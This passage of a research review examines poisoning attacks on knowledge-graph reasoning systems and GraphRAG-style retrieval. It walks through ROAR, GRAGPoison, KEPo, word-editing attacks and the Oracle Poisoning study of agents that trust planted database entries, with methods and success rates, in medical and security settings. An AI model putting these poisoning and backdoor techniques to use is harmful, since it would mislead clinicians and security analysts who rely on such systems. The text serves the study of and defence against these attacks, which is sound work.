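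By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a real and relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini was explaining its cause. Some of the answers responded to questions about discoloured eyelids that never mentioned the name. Three researchers in India also cited the preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted their paper after the hoax was revealed, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. The experiment tested chatbots, and nobody has shown that the condition entered a medical graph. But before the retraction, a graph that excluded preprints and used only peer-reviewed journals could have picked it up from the *Cureus* paper.

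## How a few false facts change the answers of a trained reasoning system

A false fact changes an embedding system's answers only after the system has trained on it. Training shifts the embeddings of the two nodes the fact connects and, to a lesser extent, those of their neighbours. Researchers first studied this effect in link prediction, where a model judges whether a single missing fact is likely to be true.

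Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, took 100 true facts that a model had to predict and tried to make the model rank them lower. They shifted the model's representations of nodes rather than relations, because a relation appears in so many facts that a few more hardly change its representation. On a graph of English words, adding six facts per target cut the share of targets that one model ranked in its top ten from 70% to 53%. Deleting one fact per target cut it to 26%. Edits one step away from the target would be harder to notice, but adding 20 such facts per target lowered the share only to 67%.

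*Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that instead add facts to make competing answers look more likely. In the paper's example, a bank's model predicts that Karl works with Joe, a mobster. The attacker adds facts that make a link between Karl and the harmless Bob look more likely, and Joe drops down the ranking. The best attack cut one model's MRR on the target facts from 0.90 to 0.57, but another version backfired and raised a different model's MRR from 0.36 to 0.53. In *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (2021), the same researchers estimated which existing fact most supported a prediction, then deleted it or added a competing fact.

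These attackers knew the whole model, including its embeddings, and edited the graph directly. An attacker with neither such knowledge nor a particular target has to change far more. In *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024) added about 27,000 false facts, equal to 10% of the graph. The share of correct answers ranked in the top ten fell from 48% to 42% for the model with the largest relative drop, and by 5% or less of its original value for several others.

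All of this work concerned single links in general-purpose test graphs. Analysts and doctors ask questions that combine several links, and the early attacks didn't show whether a false fact would still change the answer to such a question or be outweighed by the other evidence in it.

### One false link on an invented map

The invented map from the BusyBox example shows how a single link can change an answer. On that map, "targeted by" shifts a point by (3, −1), "mitigated by" shifts it by (1, 3), and credential reset lies at (5.2, 5.4). This example adds an internet-connected camera, also invented. An analyst asks what will stop malware that targets the camera, so the query starts at the camera and moves by (3, −1) and then (1, 3), a total of (4, 2).

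The camera has two true links, "targeted by" malware A at (4, 3) and "targeted by" malware B at (4, 2). Subtracting the shift from each malware's position gives the camera position that would fit that link exactly, (1, 4) for A and (1, 3) for B. If training minimises squared distances and nothing else moves, the camera settles at the average, (1, 3.5).

An attacker wants the answer to be "restart the device", which lies at (7.1, 4.2) and leaves the weak password in place. He adds one false fact, that malware C, at (10, −2), also targets the camera. On its own, this link would put the camera at (7, −1), and the average of the three positions is (3, 2).

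| | Before | After the false link |
|---|---|---|
| Camera's position | (1, 3.5) | (3, 2) |
| End of the query | (5, 5.5) | (7, 4) |
| Distance to credential reset | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Distance to restart | 2.5 | 0.2 |

The nearest answer is now "restart". The false fact mentions neither mitigation, so a reviewer reading it would have no reason to connect it with the changed advice. An exact search of the same graph would still find credential reset through A and B, and would only add whatever works against C.

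A false link has less effect when the camera has more true links. If the camera had 20 true links with the same average, one false link would move the end of the query only to about (5.3, 5.3), and credential reset would remain the nearest answer. To change the answer, the attacker would need five such links, to five pieces of malware near C. For the same reason, rare drugs were easier to promote than common ones in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

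Deleting the false link from the graph doesn't repair the answer by itself, because the system keeps the position it learned for the camera until it is retrained. *All Your Knowledge Belongs to Us* (Xi, 2025) notes that retraining is often costly and happens only periodically.

### The attacker in ROAR

Xi and colleagues extended this kind of attack to questions with several steps and conditions. They presented their method, ROAR (Reasoning Over Adversarial Representations), at the USENIX Security conference in 2023.

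The attacker can have one of two aims. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants every query that contains a chosen pattern to return a chosen answer. For example, pairing the pattern "malware that targets BusyBox" with the answer "credential reset" would mislead anyone dealing with BrickerBot. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants certain queries to return any wrong answer. In both cases, the attacker wants all other queries to work normally so that nobody notices.

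The attacker knows part of the graph and the general type of embedding, such as points or boxes. He doesn't know the training questions, the exact design of the neural networks or the questions users will ask. He builds a surrogate graph, an approximate copy of the original, from the part he knows and trains his own reasoning system on it. He plans the attack against this copy and hopes it will also work on the original.

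The attacker can reach the original system by two routes, separately or together. Knowledge poisoning puts false facts in the graph and has to happen before the system trains. Query misguiding leaves the graph alone and plants misleading evidence, or "bait", in the case under investigation, so that the user asks the wrong question. ROAR's bait can only add to the real evidence, not remove any of it.

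### How ROAR chooses false facts

Testing every possible false fact would take far too long. A single node in the security graph has about four million possible links from it, and the attacker would have to retrain the system to see the effect of each choice. ROAR instead calculates where certain nodes would have to lie for the attack to succeed, then looks for facts that would move them there.

The nodes that it moves are the starting points of the attacker's pattern and their neighbours. To find their best positions, it minimises a quantity L, which in slightly simplified notation is:

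L(φ) = mean over q in T of d(ψ(q, φ), a) + λ × mean over q in N of d(ψ(q, φ), t(q))

Here φ stands for the positions of the movable nodes, and ψ(q, φ) is the point where query q ends given those positions. T is a sample of target queries, which contain the attacker's pattern, and N is a sample of other queries. a is the position of the attacker's chosen answer, t(q) is the position of the right answer to q, and d is the distance between two points.

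The first mean is small when target queries end close to the attacker's answer. In the camera example, it falls from 2.5 to 0.2. The second mean is small when other queries still end close to their right answers. The number λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to the second mean. If λ is zero, he ignores any damage to other queries, and if it is very large, he moves almost nothing. For a targeted attack, Xi and colleagues change the formula to reward distance between the target queries and their right answers.

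The result is a set of desired positions. The attacker can't write these into the victim's system and can only add facts, so ROAR lists the possible links from the movable nodes to the rest of the graph. It keeps a link only if the graph already contains that relation between the same two categories. For example, "DDoS, launched by, BrickerBot" passes because malware launches attacks, whether or not BrickerBot launches DDoS attacks. ROAR then scores each remaining link by how well it fits the desired positions and selects the best 100.

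The false link in the camera example was cruder than the ones ROAR would choose. To make the query end at "restart", the camera should lie at (3.1, 2.2). From there, "targeted by" leads to (6.1, 1.2), so ROAR would look for malware near that point. Each such link pulls the camera less strongly than the link to C, so the attacker would need three of them to override the two true links, but each one is consistent with the position he wants.

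The procedure relies on two shortcuts. It assumes that a few added facts won't shift distant nodes, which is reasonable in a large graph. It also scores each fact separately, which ignores that two of its choices may work against each other.

### Bait in the evidence

Query misguiding applies a similar calculation to the query. ROAR works out which extra condition would move the query's result towards the attacker's answer. It then starts at that answer in the surrogate graph and follows links backwards until it reaches something that could appear as evidence.

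In an example from Xi and colleagues, an analyst wants to stop malware that targets BusyBox and permanently disables devices. The attacker wants her to reset credentials. ROAR works backwards from credential reset to Miori, malware that this measure does stop, and then to remote code execution, a type of attack that Miori launches. If the attacker's own malware also performs remote code execution, the analyst will see this and may add it to her question. The extra condition draws the answer towards credential reset.

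In this attack, everything in the graph is true, and the analyst has reported what she saw. Even if no known malware meets all three conditions, an embedding system returns the answer nearest to a compromise between them.

ROAR's search for bait requires the victim's query as input, although the attacker supposedly doesn't know what users will ask. This is a small problem for malware, since its author decides what traces it leaves and can guess how an analyst will describe them. In medicine, the bait would be a false symptom or test result in a patient's record, and the attacker would have to anticipate the rest of the record. The paper explains how someone might repackage malware to show extra behaviour, but not how they might add a false finding to a patient's record.

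### How often the attacks worked

Xi and colleagues tested ROAR on the security graph of 996,000 facts and the medical graph of 5.6 million. By default, the attacker could add 100 false facts (about 0.01% of the security graph or 0.002% of the medical graph) and two pieces of bait per query. The attacker's surrogate graph held 70% of the security graph's facts or 50% of the medical graph's.

For each type of question, the experiment used one pattern and one target answer that the system normally ranked low. The security pattern concerned flaws in Google Chrome, and the attacker wanted the system to suggest downloading a new Chrome release as the mitigation. The medical pattern concerned patients with a sore throat, and the attacker wanted the diagnosis "cold" and the treatment "throat lozenges". The table shows how often the attacker's answer appeared in the top five, and the last column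 gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) for the combined attack.

| Question | Before | Poisoning | Misguiding | Both | MRR, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which vulnerability? | 5% | 55% | 63% | 71% | 0.61 |
| Which mitigation? | 4% | 59% | 70% | 72% | 0.72 |
| Which diagnosis? | 2% | 37% | 42% | 52% | 0.43 |
| Which treatment? | 10% | 86% | 94% | 97% | 0.71 |

Misguiding worked better than poisoning on every type of question, probably because the attacker can fit the bait to each query, whereas poisoning uses one set of false facts for all queries. For comparison, Xi and colleagues adapted the attacks of Zhang and colleagues and Bhardwaj and colleagues to the same task. The better of the two reached 36% on treatment questions and at most 22% on the others. Both attacks pull the pattern's starting point towards the attacker's answer, regardless of the questions in which the pattern will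 appear.

ROAR hardly affected queries without the attacker's pattern, lowering MRR and HIT@5 by at most 0.05 across the samples. These averages could hide larger errors in the few queries that pass close to the poisoned nodes. A hospital or company that checked its system with a general set of test questions would probably see nothing wrong.

When the aim was only to make the system fail, the combined attack removed most of the right answers on three of the four questions. The share of target queries with the right answer in the top five fell from 98% to 6% for vulnerabilities, from 91% to 6% for mitigations and from 66% to 1% for diagnoses. For treatments it fell less, from 78% to 45%. Poisoning alone did much less damage, leaving the right vulnerability in the top five for 72% of queries.

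Treatments were thus the easiest answers for an attacker to insert and the hardest correct answers to remove. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the many diagnoses linked to each treatment. A drug that suits many diseases is close to many possible queries, so an attacker can easily add one more such drug to the list but will struggle to push out all the suitable ones.

### What helps and hinders the attacker

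An attacker does not need a copy of the whole graph. The attack worked almost as well when the surrogate contained only half of the medical graph or 70% of the security graph. Its performance dropped sharply once the overlap between the surrogate and the original fell below about 30% for medicine and 50% for security, because facts chosen to fit the surrogate no longer fitted the original.

The attacks weaken more when the attacker doesn't know the type of embedding. When the surrogate system used boxes and the victim used points, or the reverse, the combined attack's gain in HIT@5 shrank by between a third and a half. For example, its gain for mitigations fell from 68 percentage points to 40. Poisoning alone lost even more of its gain on the security questions, dropping from 50 points to 14 for vulnerabilities. Xi and colleagues say that ROAR "retains its effectiveness" in this setting,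 which is fair for the combined attack but generous for poisoning alone.

Questions with more conditions resisted the attack better. Each condition is another piece of evidence about the answer, and the false facts disturb only one of them. An analyst who enters four independent observations is safer than one who enters two, as long as none of the four is bait. Longer chains of links made questions more vulnerable. Each step in a chain adds some error to the estimate, so a long chain constrains the answer only loosely and the attacker's short pattern outweighs it.

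The attack also weakens as the attacker's own pattern gets longer, because he plants his facts around the pattern's starting point and their influence fades with every step towards the answer. The default patterns had one or two steps. With three or four steps, the combined attack still put the attacker's answer in the top five for at least 44% of the security queries.

The combined attack remained effective when the graph was incomplete. Xi and colleagues deleted a quarter of the vulnerabilities and diagnoses, then asked about the missing ones, as an analyst might ask about a newly discovered flaw. The attack still raised HIT@5 by 64 points for mitigations and 77 points for treatments.

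Adding more false facts and bait helped only up to a point. One piece of bait with no false facts raised HIT@5 by 44 points, and the combined attack came close to its best result with 50 to 100 false facts and one or two pieces of bait. The backdoor attack did worse with 200 false facts than with fewer, probably because ROAR picks facts one by one and some of the extra ones interfered with each other.

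### How much the results prove

The 97% figure for treatments counts any place in the top five. The paper doesn't report how often the attacker's answer came first, but the two published averages, HIT@5 and MRR, limit the possible range. Queries where it came second to fifth each contribute between 1/5 and 1/2 to the MRR, and the 3% where it ranked lower contribute at most 1/6 each. An MRR of 0.71 is then possible only if the attacker's answer came first in about 44% to 65% of queries. For mitigations, the same calculation gives 63% to 72%. So the attack on the security graph, which looks weaker by HIT@5, was probably at least as good at reaching first place. Which measure matters more depends on whether the user acts on the top answer or reads the whole list. For a user who reads the whole list, it also matters whether the right answer is still there, which the backdoor results don't show.

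The chosen answers were also mild. Throat lozenges for a sore throat would harm almost nobody, and downloading a new Chrome release is often good advice. But ROAR can evidently promote an absurd answer too, at least in a graph of 15,000 nodes. In a test on a general-knowledge graph, the attacker targeted queries involving the degree Doctor of Medicine and chose *The Communist Manifesto* as the answer. It went from never appearing in the top five to appearing there in 88% of cases. This makes it less likely that ROAR succeeded with the mild answers because they were already nearly right. Nobody has shown that ROAR can promote a dangerous drug in the medical graph, where safe and unsafe drugs for a disease may lie at very different distances from the query.

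The percentages come from many queries but few attacks. All the medical treatment queries shared one pattern and one target, so 97% is the success rate of a single attack across many patients with sore throats, not the share of attackers with different aims who would succeed. The security tests were somewhat broader, with two further patterns.

The surrogate graph was unrealistically close to the victim's. Xi and colleagues made it by randomly deleting facts from the victim's graph, so all the remaining facts and names matched. A real attacker would build a copy from public sources or by querying the system, and the copy would contain errors and facts that the victim's graph lacks. Xi later tested the querying method. Starting with half of the public facts and using 500,000 queries, Xi's program reconstructed part of a security graph that the system was supposed to hide. It recovered 90%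 of the hidden links, and 82% of the links it reported were real, but it didn't recover the names of the hidden nodes. Google's service allows 100,000 free queries a day, so this would take five days there, but a hospital's internal system would not normally accept queries from outsiders. Xi argues that a stolen structure is enough to plan a poisoning attack, but didn't carry one out.

A hundred false facts make up a tiny share of a graph, but inserting them is a lot of work for an outsider. Xi and colleagues wrote theirs directly into the graph. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, each fake abstract carried one false link. At that rate, ROAR's default attack would need 100 fake papers, and the link would have to be extracted correctly from every one. Inserting that many facts seems more feasible in a security graph, because one threat report can contain many facts and may be added within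 hours. Bait is also limited in practice, because malware with extra behaviour must still run.

Removing the facts behind the test questions may also have helped the attacker. A working system would contain many of those facts, which would support the right answer. The experiments also involved no live system and no human user. A doctor might have ignored the lozenges, and an analyst might have noticed that the recommended measure didn't fit the malware. The experiments show that a small number of well-chosen facts can change a trained system's answers, but not that people would act on those answers.

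### Later attacks on embeddings

ROAR's published results became more modest as its assumptions changed. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the work, reported success rates above 99% in both security and drug repurposing. That version mainly explains the method for an attacker who knows the victim's model. The 2023 paper assumes the attacker has only partial knowledge, and its combined attack puts the chosen answer in the top five for 71% or 72% of security queries. The tasks also differ, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show how much the missing knowledge weakens the attack.

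No independent team appears to have published a repeat of ROAR's experiments. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024), a survey, covers ROAR among attacks on embeddings and says that work on the subject is still at an early stage. It also describes an attack by You and colleagues that plants short chains of facts instead of separate ones. Each chain indirectly supports a false fact, and each link joins entities of the right type. The attack doesn't need access to the victim's model and leaves predictions about true facts largely intact. Because the attack promotes single facts, it doesn't test ROAR's claim about questions with several conditions.

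Researchers have since studied language models as both tools and targets of attack. *LLMAtKGE* (2025) uses a language model to choose attacks on graph embeddings and explain the choice. *BadSKP* (2026) attacks systems that turn part of a graph into a list of numbers and feed it directly to a language model. The attack makes the model refuse to answer or go off topic when a question involves a node the attacker has chosen. In the stronger versions, the attacker can also tamper with the component that produces the numbers, but *BadSKP* doesn't claim that this is possible in every working system.

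*Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (2026) describes the later attacks most similar to query misguiding. It tests systems that use a neural network to follow links from a question to its answer. The attacks replace the word for a relation with a synonym, reverse the order of the steps or add a distracting condition. None of these changes alters the right answer, so any new error comes from the system. ROAR's bait is harder to judge, because an extra symptom or type of attack may be a good reason to change the answer.

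*Oracle Poisoning* (2026) studies agents that query a graph directly and calls ROAR the closest earlier work. ROAR changes the answers to multi-step questions and can promote an answer the attacker chooses, but the paper wrongly describes it as an attack that lowers the accuracy of link prediction. The two attacks do work differently, because ROAR has to move nodes on a map that the attacker can't see, whereas an agent that queries the graph receives the false fact itself and may treat it as true.

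## What happens when a language model reads a corrupted graph

Unlike the embedding systems that ROAR attacks, a language model reads a false fact as text, alongside any true facts the software retrieved for the same question. To change the answer, an attacker has to get the false fact into the graph, make sure the software retrieves it, and make it more convincing than the true facts. In GraphRAG, the attacker usually has to put the false fact in a document. An agent that queries an existing graph can also receive false facts that someone wrote directly into the database.

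### From a document to an answer

*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of how to mitigate Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Two documents may each hold half of the answer. One says that Stuxnet uses DLL injection, a way of making a running program load hostile code. The other says that blocking suspicious behaviour on the computer prevents DLL injection. When GraphRAG builds its graph, it merges both documents' mentions of DLL injection into one node, which connects the two halves.

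Local search then chooses which facts the model will see. It starts from the nodes whose descriptions are most similar to the question and ranks the links that touch them. Links between two selected nodes rank above links that touch only one, and within each category, links whose nodes have many other links rank higher. It also ranks the summaries of communities (groups of closely linked nodes), putting the communities with the most selected nodes first. The model can read a false fact only if that fact ranks high enough to be included.

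### Why plain false passages often fail

PoisonedRAG is an attack designed for plain document retrieval. For each question they expect, the attacker plants passages that repeat the question and then state a false answer. Similarity search finds these passages easily because they contain the user's question.

Liang and colleagues tested this attack on about 300 questions in each of several subjects, with five short passages per question. With plain retrieval, the model answered 97% of the security questions and 70% of the medical ones incorrectly. With Microsoft's GraphRAG, it answered 68% and 59% incorrectly. In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between the two systems on another set of medical questions. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 72% of them against plain retrieval, but on only 15% against GraphRAG's local search and 10% against its global search.

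The two teams used different questions and texts, and counted success differently. Chen and colleagues counted only answers that matched the attacker's. The main formula in *GraphRAG under Fire* counts any wrong answer, including one the system would have given without an attack.

A plain lie can get lost at several steps. The repeated question usually contains no complete fact, so the extraction step has nothing to store. Hidden commands to the model, such as an order to ignore its instructions, tend to disappear for the same reason. If a true and a false statement appear in the same passage, the model tends to write the description that agrees with the rest of the text. A false link that gets into the graph often leads to a node with few other links, so it ranks low in the search and sits in a small community that the software seldom retrieves.

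### Making the false fact fit

Liang and colleagues designed GRAGPoison, an attack that replaces a fact the model uses to reach an answer, rather than planting a false answer directly. The questions "How can we mitigate Stuxnet?" and "How can we detect Stuxnet?" both depend on the technique that Stuxnet uses, so one false technique corrupts both answers.

The attacker sees neither the graph nor the documents behind it. A language model infers which facts are probably needed to answer the expected questions. The program then picks the fact shared by the most questions, sets those questions aside, and repeats until it has covered every question. For each chosen fact, the model writes text that presents a false replacement as a recent change, with a date and a reason. The text doesn't openly contradict the old fact, which could have been true until the change. Further false facts link the replacement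 to other nodes, which raises its rank and places it in a larger community.

| Attack and system | Medical questions | Security questions |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG against plain retrieval | 69.5% | 97.4% |
| PoisonedRAG against GraphRAG | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| GRAGPoison against GraphRAG | 75.8% | 96.4% |

On average, each planted fact affected 3.2 medical or 2.3 security questions, so GRAGPoison also needed somewhat less text per question than PoisonedRAG. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong answer, success fell only slightly, to 74% in medicine and 95% in security. GRAGPoison still succeeded on 73% of medical and 97% of security questions when the attacker used Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download.

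Liang and colleagues then removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered, this time giving the attacker knowledge of the graph. Without the supporting links, success was 40 to 60 percentage points lower. Without the claim that the change was recent, success fell by 33 points on security questions but by only 5 on medical ones, probably because malware authors do change their methods, so a reported update is easy to believe, whereas the cause of a disease doesn't change from one month to the next. The researchers also chose dates after the end of the model's training, so the model had no knowledge of its own about the supposed event.

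Chen and colleagues developed the idea of a recent change into a complete false history. Their attack, KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison), invents an earlier background, leads from it to the true fact, and then presents the false fact as the latest development. They explain the advantage through perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text Y of n tokens (words or parts of words) that follows known facts X:

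perplexity = p(Y | X)^(−1/n)

As an invented example, suppose a model gives a four-token false statement a probability of 1/10,000 on its own, which is a perplexity of 10. An attacker then puts a forged linking story of four tokens in front of it. If the story has a probability of 1/1,000 and makes the false statement almost certain to follow, all eight tokens together have a probability of about 1/1,000 and a perplexity of about 2.4. The paper's derivation also assumes that the story makes the false statement almost certain. Its experiments support the general idea. On questions about works of fiction, removing the forged story cut the attack's success rate against LightRAG, a simpler relative of Microsoft's system, from 63% to 37%.

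On medical questions, KEPo produced the attacker's answer in 63% of cases with GraphRAG's local search and 43% with global search. GraphRAG had answered some of these questions wrongly even before the attack. Among the questions it had answered correctly, the figures were 51% and 38%. Global search resisted the attack better because it ranks whole communities by their summaries, and a little false text changes a summary of many true facts only slightly.

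GRAGPoison reached only 29% with local search in the same medical test, compared with 76% in its own paper. Counting only responses that gave the attacker's chosen answer doesn't explain the gap, since GRAGPoison had reached 74% by that measure. The medical questions may have shared fewer facts, which would remove its main advantage, or researchers may tune their own attack more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Either way, an attack's success rate on one set of questions doesn't reliably predict its rate on another.

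Both attacks require the attacker to know roughly what users will ask. As with ROAR's bait, this is harder to predict for a particular patient than for well-known malware. KEPo's attacker must also ask the system each question beforehand to learn its normal answer.

### Changing a few words

An attacker who can edit a trusted source, such as a Wikipedia article, may not need to add any passages. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to attack by editing existing text.

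To change a chosen answer, their program looks for a community in which the subject of the question is central and the summary is short, so that a small edit has a large effect. It gives each community a score:

V = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + length)

D measures how many links the subject has within the community, C measures how often the shortest routes between other nodes pass through the subject, and the length is the length of the community's summary. The program then ranks the passages about the subject and its neighbours, and a language model rewrites the top few. Rewriting one passage produced 56% of the chosen answers, rewriting two produced 81%, and rewriting three produced 91%.

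The much-quoted success rate of 93.1% is for *The Little Prince*, the highest of the three texts tested. The rates for Wikipedia articles on the 2007–2008 financial crisis and Japan's asset price bubble were 89.5% and 91.2%. The 48-word edit emphasized in the paper was the smallest that was enough; the average was 155 words for *The Little Prince* and more than 300 for each article.

The other attack lowers accuracy in general. It weakens the clues the software uses to recognise when two passages refer to the same thing, for example by replacing a pronoun with a vague phrase or changing the form of a name. Each sentence keeps roughly its original meaning, but the merging step creates several nodes where there should be one, and chains of links between passages break. Changing sixty words in an article on the Russo-Ukrainian War cut the accuracy of Microsoft's GraphRAG from 95% to 50% and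 LightRAG's from 90% to 45%. Replacing words with synonyms without regard to these clues lowered accuracy only to 85%.

After the edits, Microsoft's graph had nearly as many nodes as before (327 instead of 347), but only 56% of the original nodes and 28% of the original links remained. Some of this change may not be due to the edits, since a language model can extract different facts each time it processes the same text, and Wen and colleagues report no comparison with a second graph built from the unedited article. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of the edits' effect, although with 20 to 30 questions per text it amounts to roughly ten answers.

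The paper reports that the edits changed less than 0.05% of the text, based on totals of 134,072 words for the war article and 94,496 for *The Little Prince*. The English translation of *The Little Prince* has only about 17,000 words, so these totals may be character counts. If so, the true share is several times larger, though still well under 1% for the attack on general accuracy.

Each graph in these tests came from a single document, so the results apply best to subjects with only one source, such as new malware that a single company has described.

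The attack on chosen answers also needs information about the graph. Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the graph, yet their formula uses its communities and links. Chen and colleagues left the attack out of their comparison because it needs access to the database. If the documents are public, an attacker could build a surrogate graph from them. An attacker could also question the system, as Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) did in *Graphs Don't Stay Secret* with private graphs built from company emails and medical dialogues. In their best result, on the email graph, they asked at most a few dozen questions per node and recovered 81% of the links around the chosen nodes, and 85% of the links they reported were correct.

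### Is the graph or the text the easier target?

GraphRAG systems give the model both graph facts and original passages, so an attacker can target either. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, compared the two kinds of attack on a LightRAG system that answered 150 questions about UK building regulations, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. Its preregistered prediction was that graph poisoning would work better than plain false passages.

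Both attacks planted five passages per question. The plain passages followed PoisonedRAG, and the graph-poisoning passages followed GRAGPoison's method of attacking shared facts. An attack succeeded on a question only if the answer gave the attacker's value and omitted the correct one in at least two of three repeats. The plain passages succeeded on 33 questions (22%) and graph poisoning on 22 (15%), the opposite of the prediction. The difference did not meet the significance threshold that the thesis had set to account for multiple tests, so it does not show that plain passages work better. But the results also don't support the idea that the graph is the weaker point.

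These rates are much lower than those in *GraphRAG under Fire*, partly because of the scoring. The correct value was missing from about 61% of the answers after plain poisoning and 51% after graph poisoning, but the attacker's value often did not replace it. The thesis also used a newer language model and did not test GRAGPoison at full strength. He left the claim of a recent change out of the graph poisoning to compare the two targets without that extra advantage.

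A small separate trial suggests how much that claim matters. It used invented official amendments to three building rules, with each rule queried six times. All 18 answers repeated the false value and described it as the current requirement. Under strict scoring, none counted as a successful attack because the answers also gave the true value as the older rule. A builder would probably follow the newer rule, so this scoring can miss harmful answers.

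The plain passages could cause wrong answers without displacing the correct evidence. Even with only one planted passage per question, the system cited it every time, usually beside several genuine sources, and the model had to choose between them. How strongly an answer was worded was a poor guide to whether the model had chosen correctly. In one comparison, poisoning lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points, while the share of strongly worded answers fell by only 4.

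LightRAG's descriptions of nodes and links can also carry false claims, which is easy to overlook. The descriptions do not record which document each statement came from. In two cases that He examined closely in the thesis, a filter had removed every planted passage, but the false claim still reached the model through these descriptions.

### Agents that query the graph directly

*Oracle Poisoning*, from May 2026, concerns agents that query a graph database and reason from the results. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere worked with a graph of 42 million nodes that describes software in active use. Its nodes include functions and packages, and its links record function calls and dependencies. Developers' agents access the graph through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data.

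The paper lists five conditions that make such a system vulnerable:

1. Agents query a structured store of data.
2. An attacker can write to it, often because every tool connection shares one database account.
3. Individual entries carry no provenance.
4. Agents treat query results as true.
5. Nothing checks the entries against the original source.

The main test concerned SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands where a program expects ordinary input. The researchers added three functions to the graph, including one that supposedly cleaned the input first. No such function existed in the software. Before the change, an agent found no record of the code path and answered that it could not confirm any protection. Afterwards, it reasoned soundly from the false links and concluded that the risk appeared to be under control.

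The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 30 times each. The models chose to call a query tool, which returned the same false data every time instead of querying the 42-million-node graph. One trial timed out, and the model accepted the claim in the other 269. The researchers repeated the trials with a live database that held the false entries and got nearly identical results. They also tested a false software package that appeared to be the latest version, and the attack succeeded in all 270 trials.

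The figure of 269 out of 269 depends on a scoring decision. Six of the 30 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were first scored as "mixed" because they accepted the claim but added reservations. The researchers moved them to "trusts" after deciding that the reservations had no bearing on whether the data was genuine. If those six answers are still counted as "mixed", Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim in 80% of trials, and the total falls to 263 of 269. The trials also all repeated one question with one set of false data, so they show that the result is stable across nine models but don't show whether other deceptions would work.

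The form of the question mattered far more than the scoring. In the main test, the researchers asked directly whether the code was protected against SQL injection. When they instead asked three of the models for a general analysis of the function's security, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models often gave a cautious analysis without giving a verdict, so the lower rates don't show that they had noticed the false entry.

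None of the three models in this test accepted a function whose name contained an obvious warning sign such as "hack". Attacks succeeded in between 15% and 32% of trials when the function had a reasonable name but a suspicious detail, such as the wrong file type. All three models accepted the entry once it followed the graph's naming conventions and cited OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. An attacker could learn those conventions by reading the graph.

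An attacker can also change an existing entry instead of adding one. The researchers marked a real function as safe and reviewed by the security team, and the three models accepted this in every completed trial. Showing the models the original entry made almost no difference, probably because developers often do fix such problems.

For some models, whether they accepted false data depended on how it reached them. GPT-5.1 never accepted the data when it was pasted into the user's message, but always accepted the same data when a tool returned it. GPT-4o always accepted it in both cases. A hospital or company that tests a model by pasting in false records could therefore wrongly conclude that its agent is safe.

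The paper includes no comparison with people. A developer who saw only the same query results might well have reached the same conclusion, since nothing in the results showed that the function was false. The outcome may therefore reflect reliance on a single source more than a weakness specific to language models.

All three companies have since released newer models, and the exact rates may not apply to those models. Newer models aren't necessarily safer in this respect. In a small trial with pasted data and five attempts per model, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 rejected the claim every time, while the later Sonnet 4.6 accepted it every time.

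### Plausible errors and obvious ones

One scenario in *Oracle Poisoning* mostly failed. The researchers planted examples of insecure code in the graph, such as code that skips the check of a website's security certificate, and labelled them as the organisation's usual practice. In ten trials with each of three models, acceptance ranged from 0% to 20%. The models had learned from other sources that such code is dangerous, but they had no comparable knowledge about whether a particular function existed in a particular company's software.

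Medical facts probably differ in the same way. A language model has read a great deal about common drugs, so it may reject a false claim that contradicts all of it. It will have read much less about a rare disease or a drug approved last month.

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack built around this difference. It targets systems that store medical images with their written reports instead of using a knowledge graph. Given a new scan, the software finds the most similar stored image and passes that image and its report to a model that can read both.

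The attacker knows roughly what the stored images look like, but not which patients' scans the system will receive. Scans of the same part of the body look alike, so they fall into clusters. The attacker takes an image near the middle of each cluster and changes its pixels slightly so that the software rates it as similar to many other scans. The attacker then alters the attached report, staying within the range of reasonable medical disagreement to keep the model from correcting the error. The changes make a finding sound less severe, replace the diagnosis with one that looks similar on a scan, or turn advice for an immediate scan into advice for a follow-up in six months.

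The researchers planted 40 altered entries, less than 1% of each database, and tested five models. Poisoning lowered average performance across all tasks by 8.78%, but the effect varied widely. GPT-4o's score for classifying images of bowel tissue, on a scale where random guessing scores 0%, dropped from 93% to 78% with one search component and to 71% with another. GPT-5's score on yes-or-no questions about one set of chest X-rays fell by less than two points.

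This average fall is far smaller than the success rates for GRAGPoison or KEPo, but those attackers knew the questions in advance. This attacker did not, which is closer to the position of an outsider who wants to disrupt a hospital's system. For many of the test questions, the software never retrieved an altered entry. When it did, the models usually performed much worse.

### What carries over to clinical and threat graphs

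The evidence is most direct for the GraphRAG attacks, because Liang and colleagues tested theirs on medical and security questions and Chen and colleagues tested KEPo on medical ones. Both teams used sets of test questions, not the systems that clinicians or analysts work with. An attacker has an easier route into a security team's graph than into a graph of approved clinical guidelines, because security teams import data faster. Security teams also often ask about events too recent for the model to know about.

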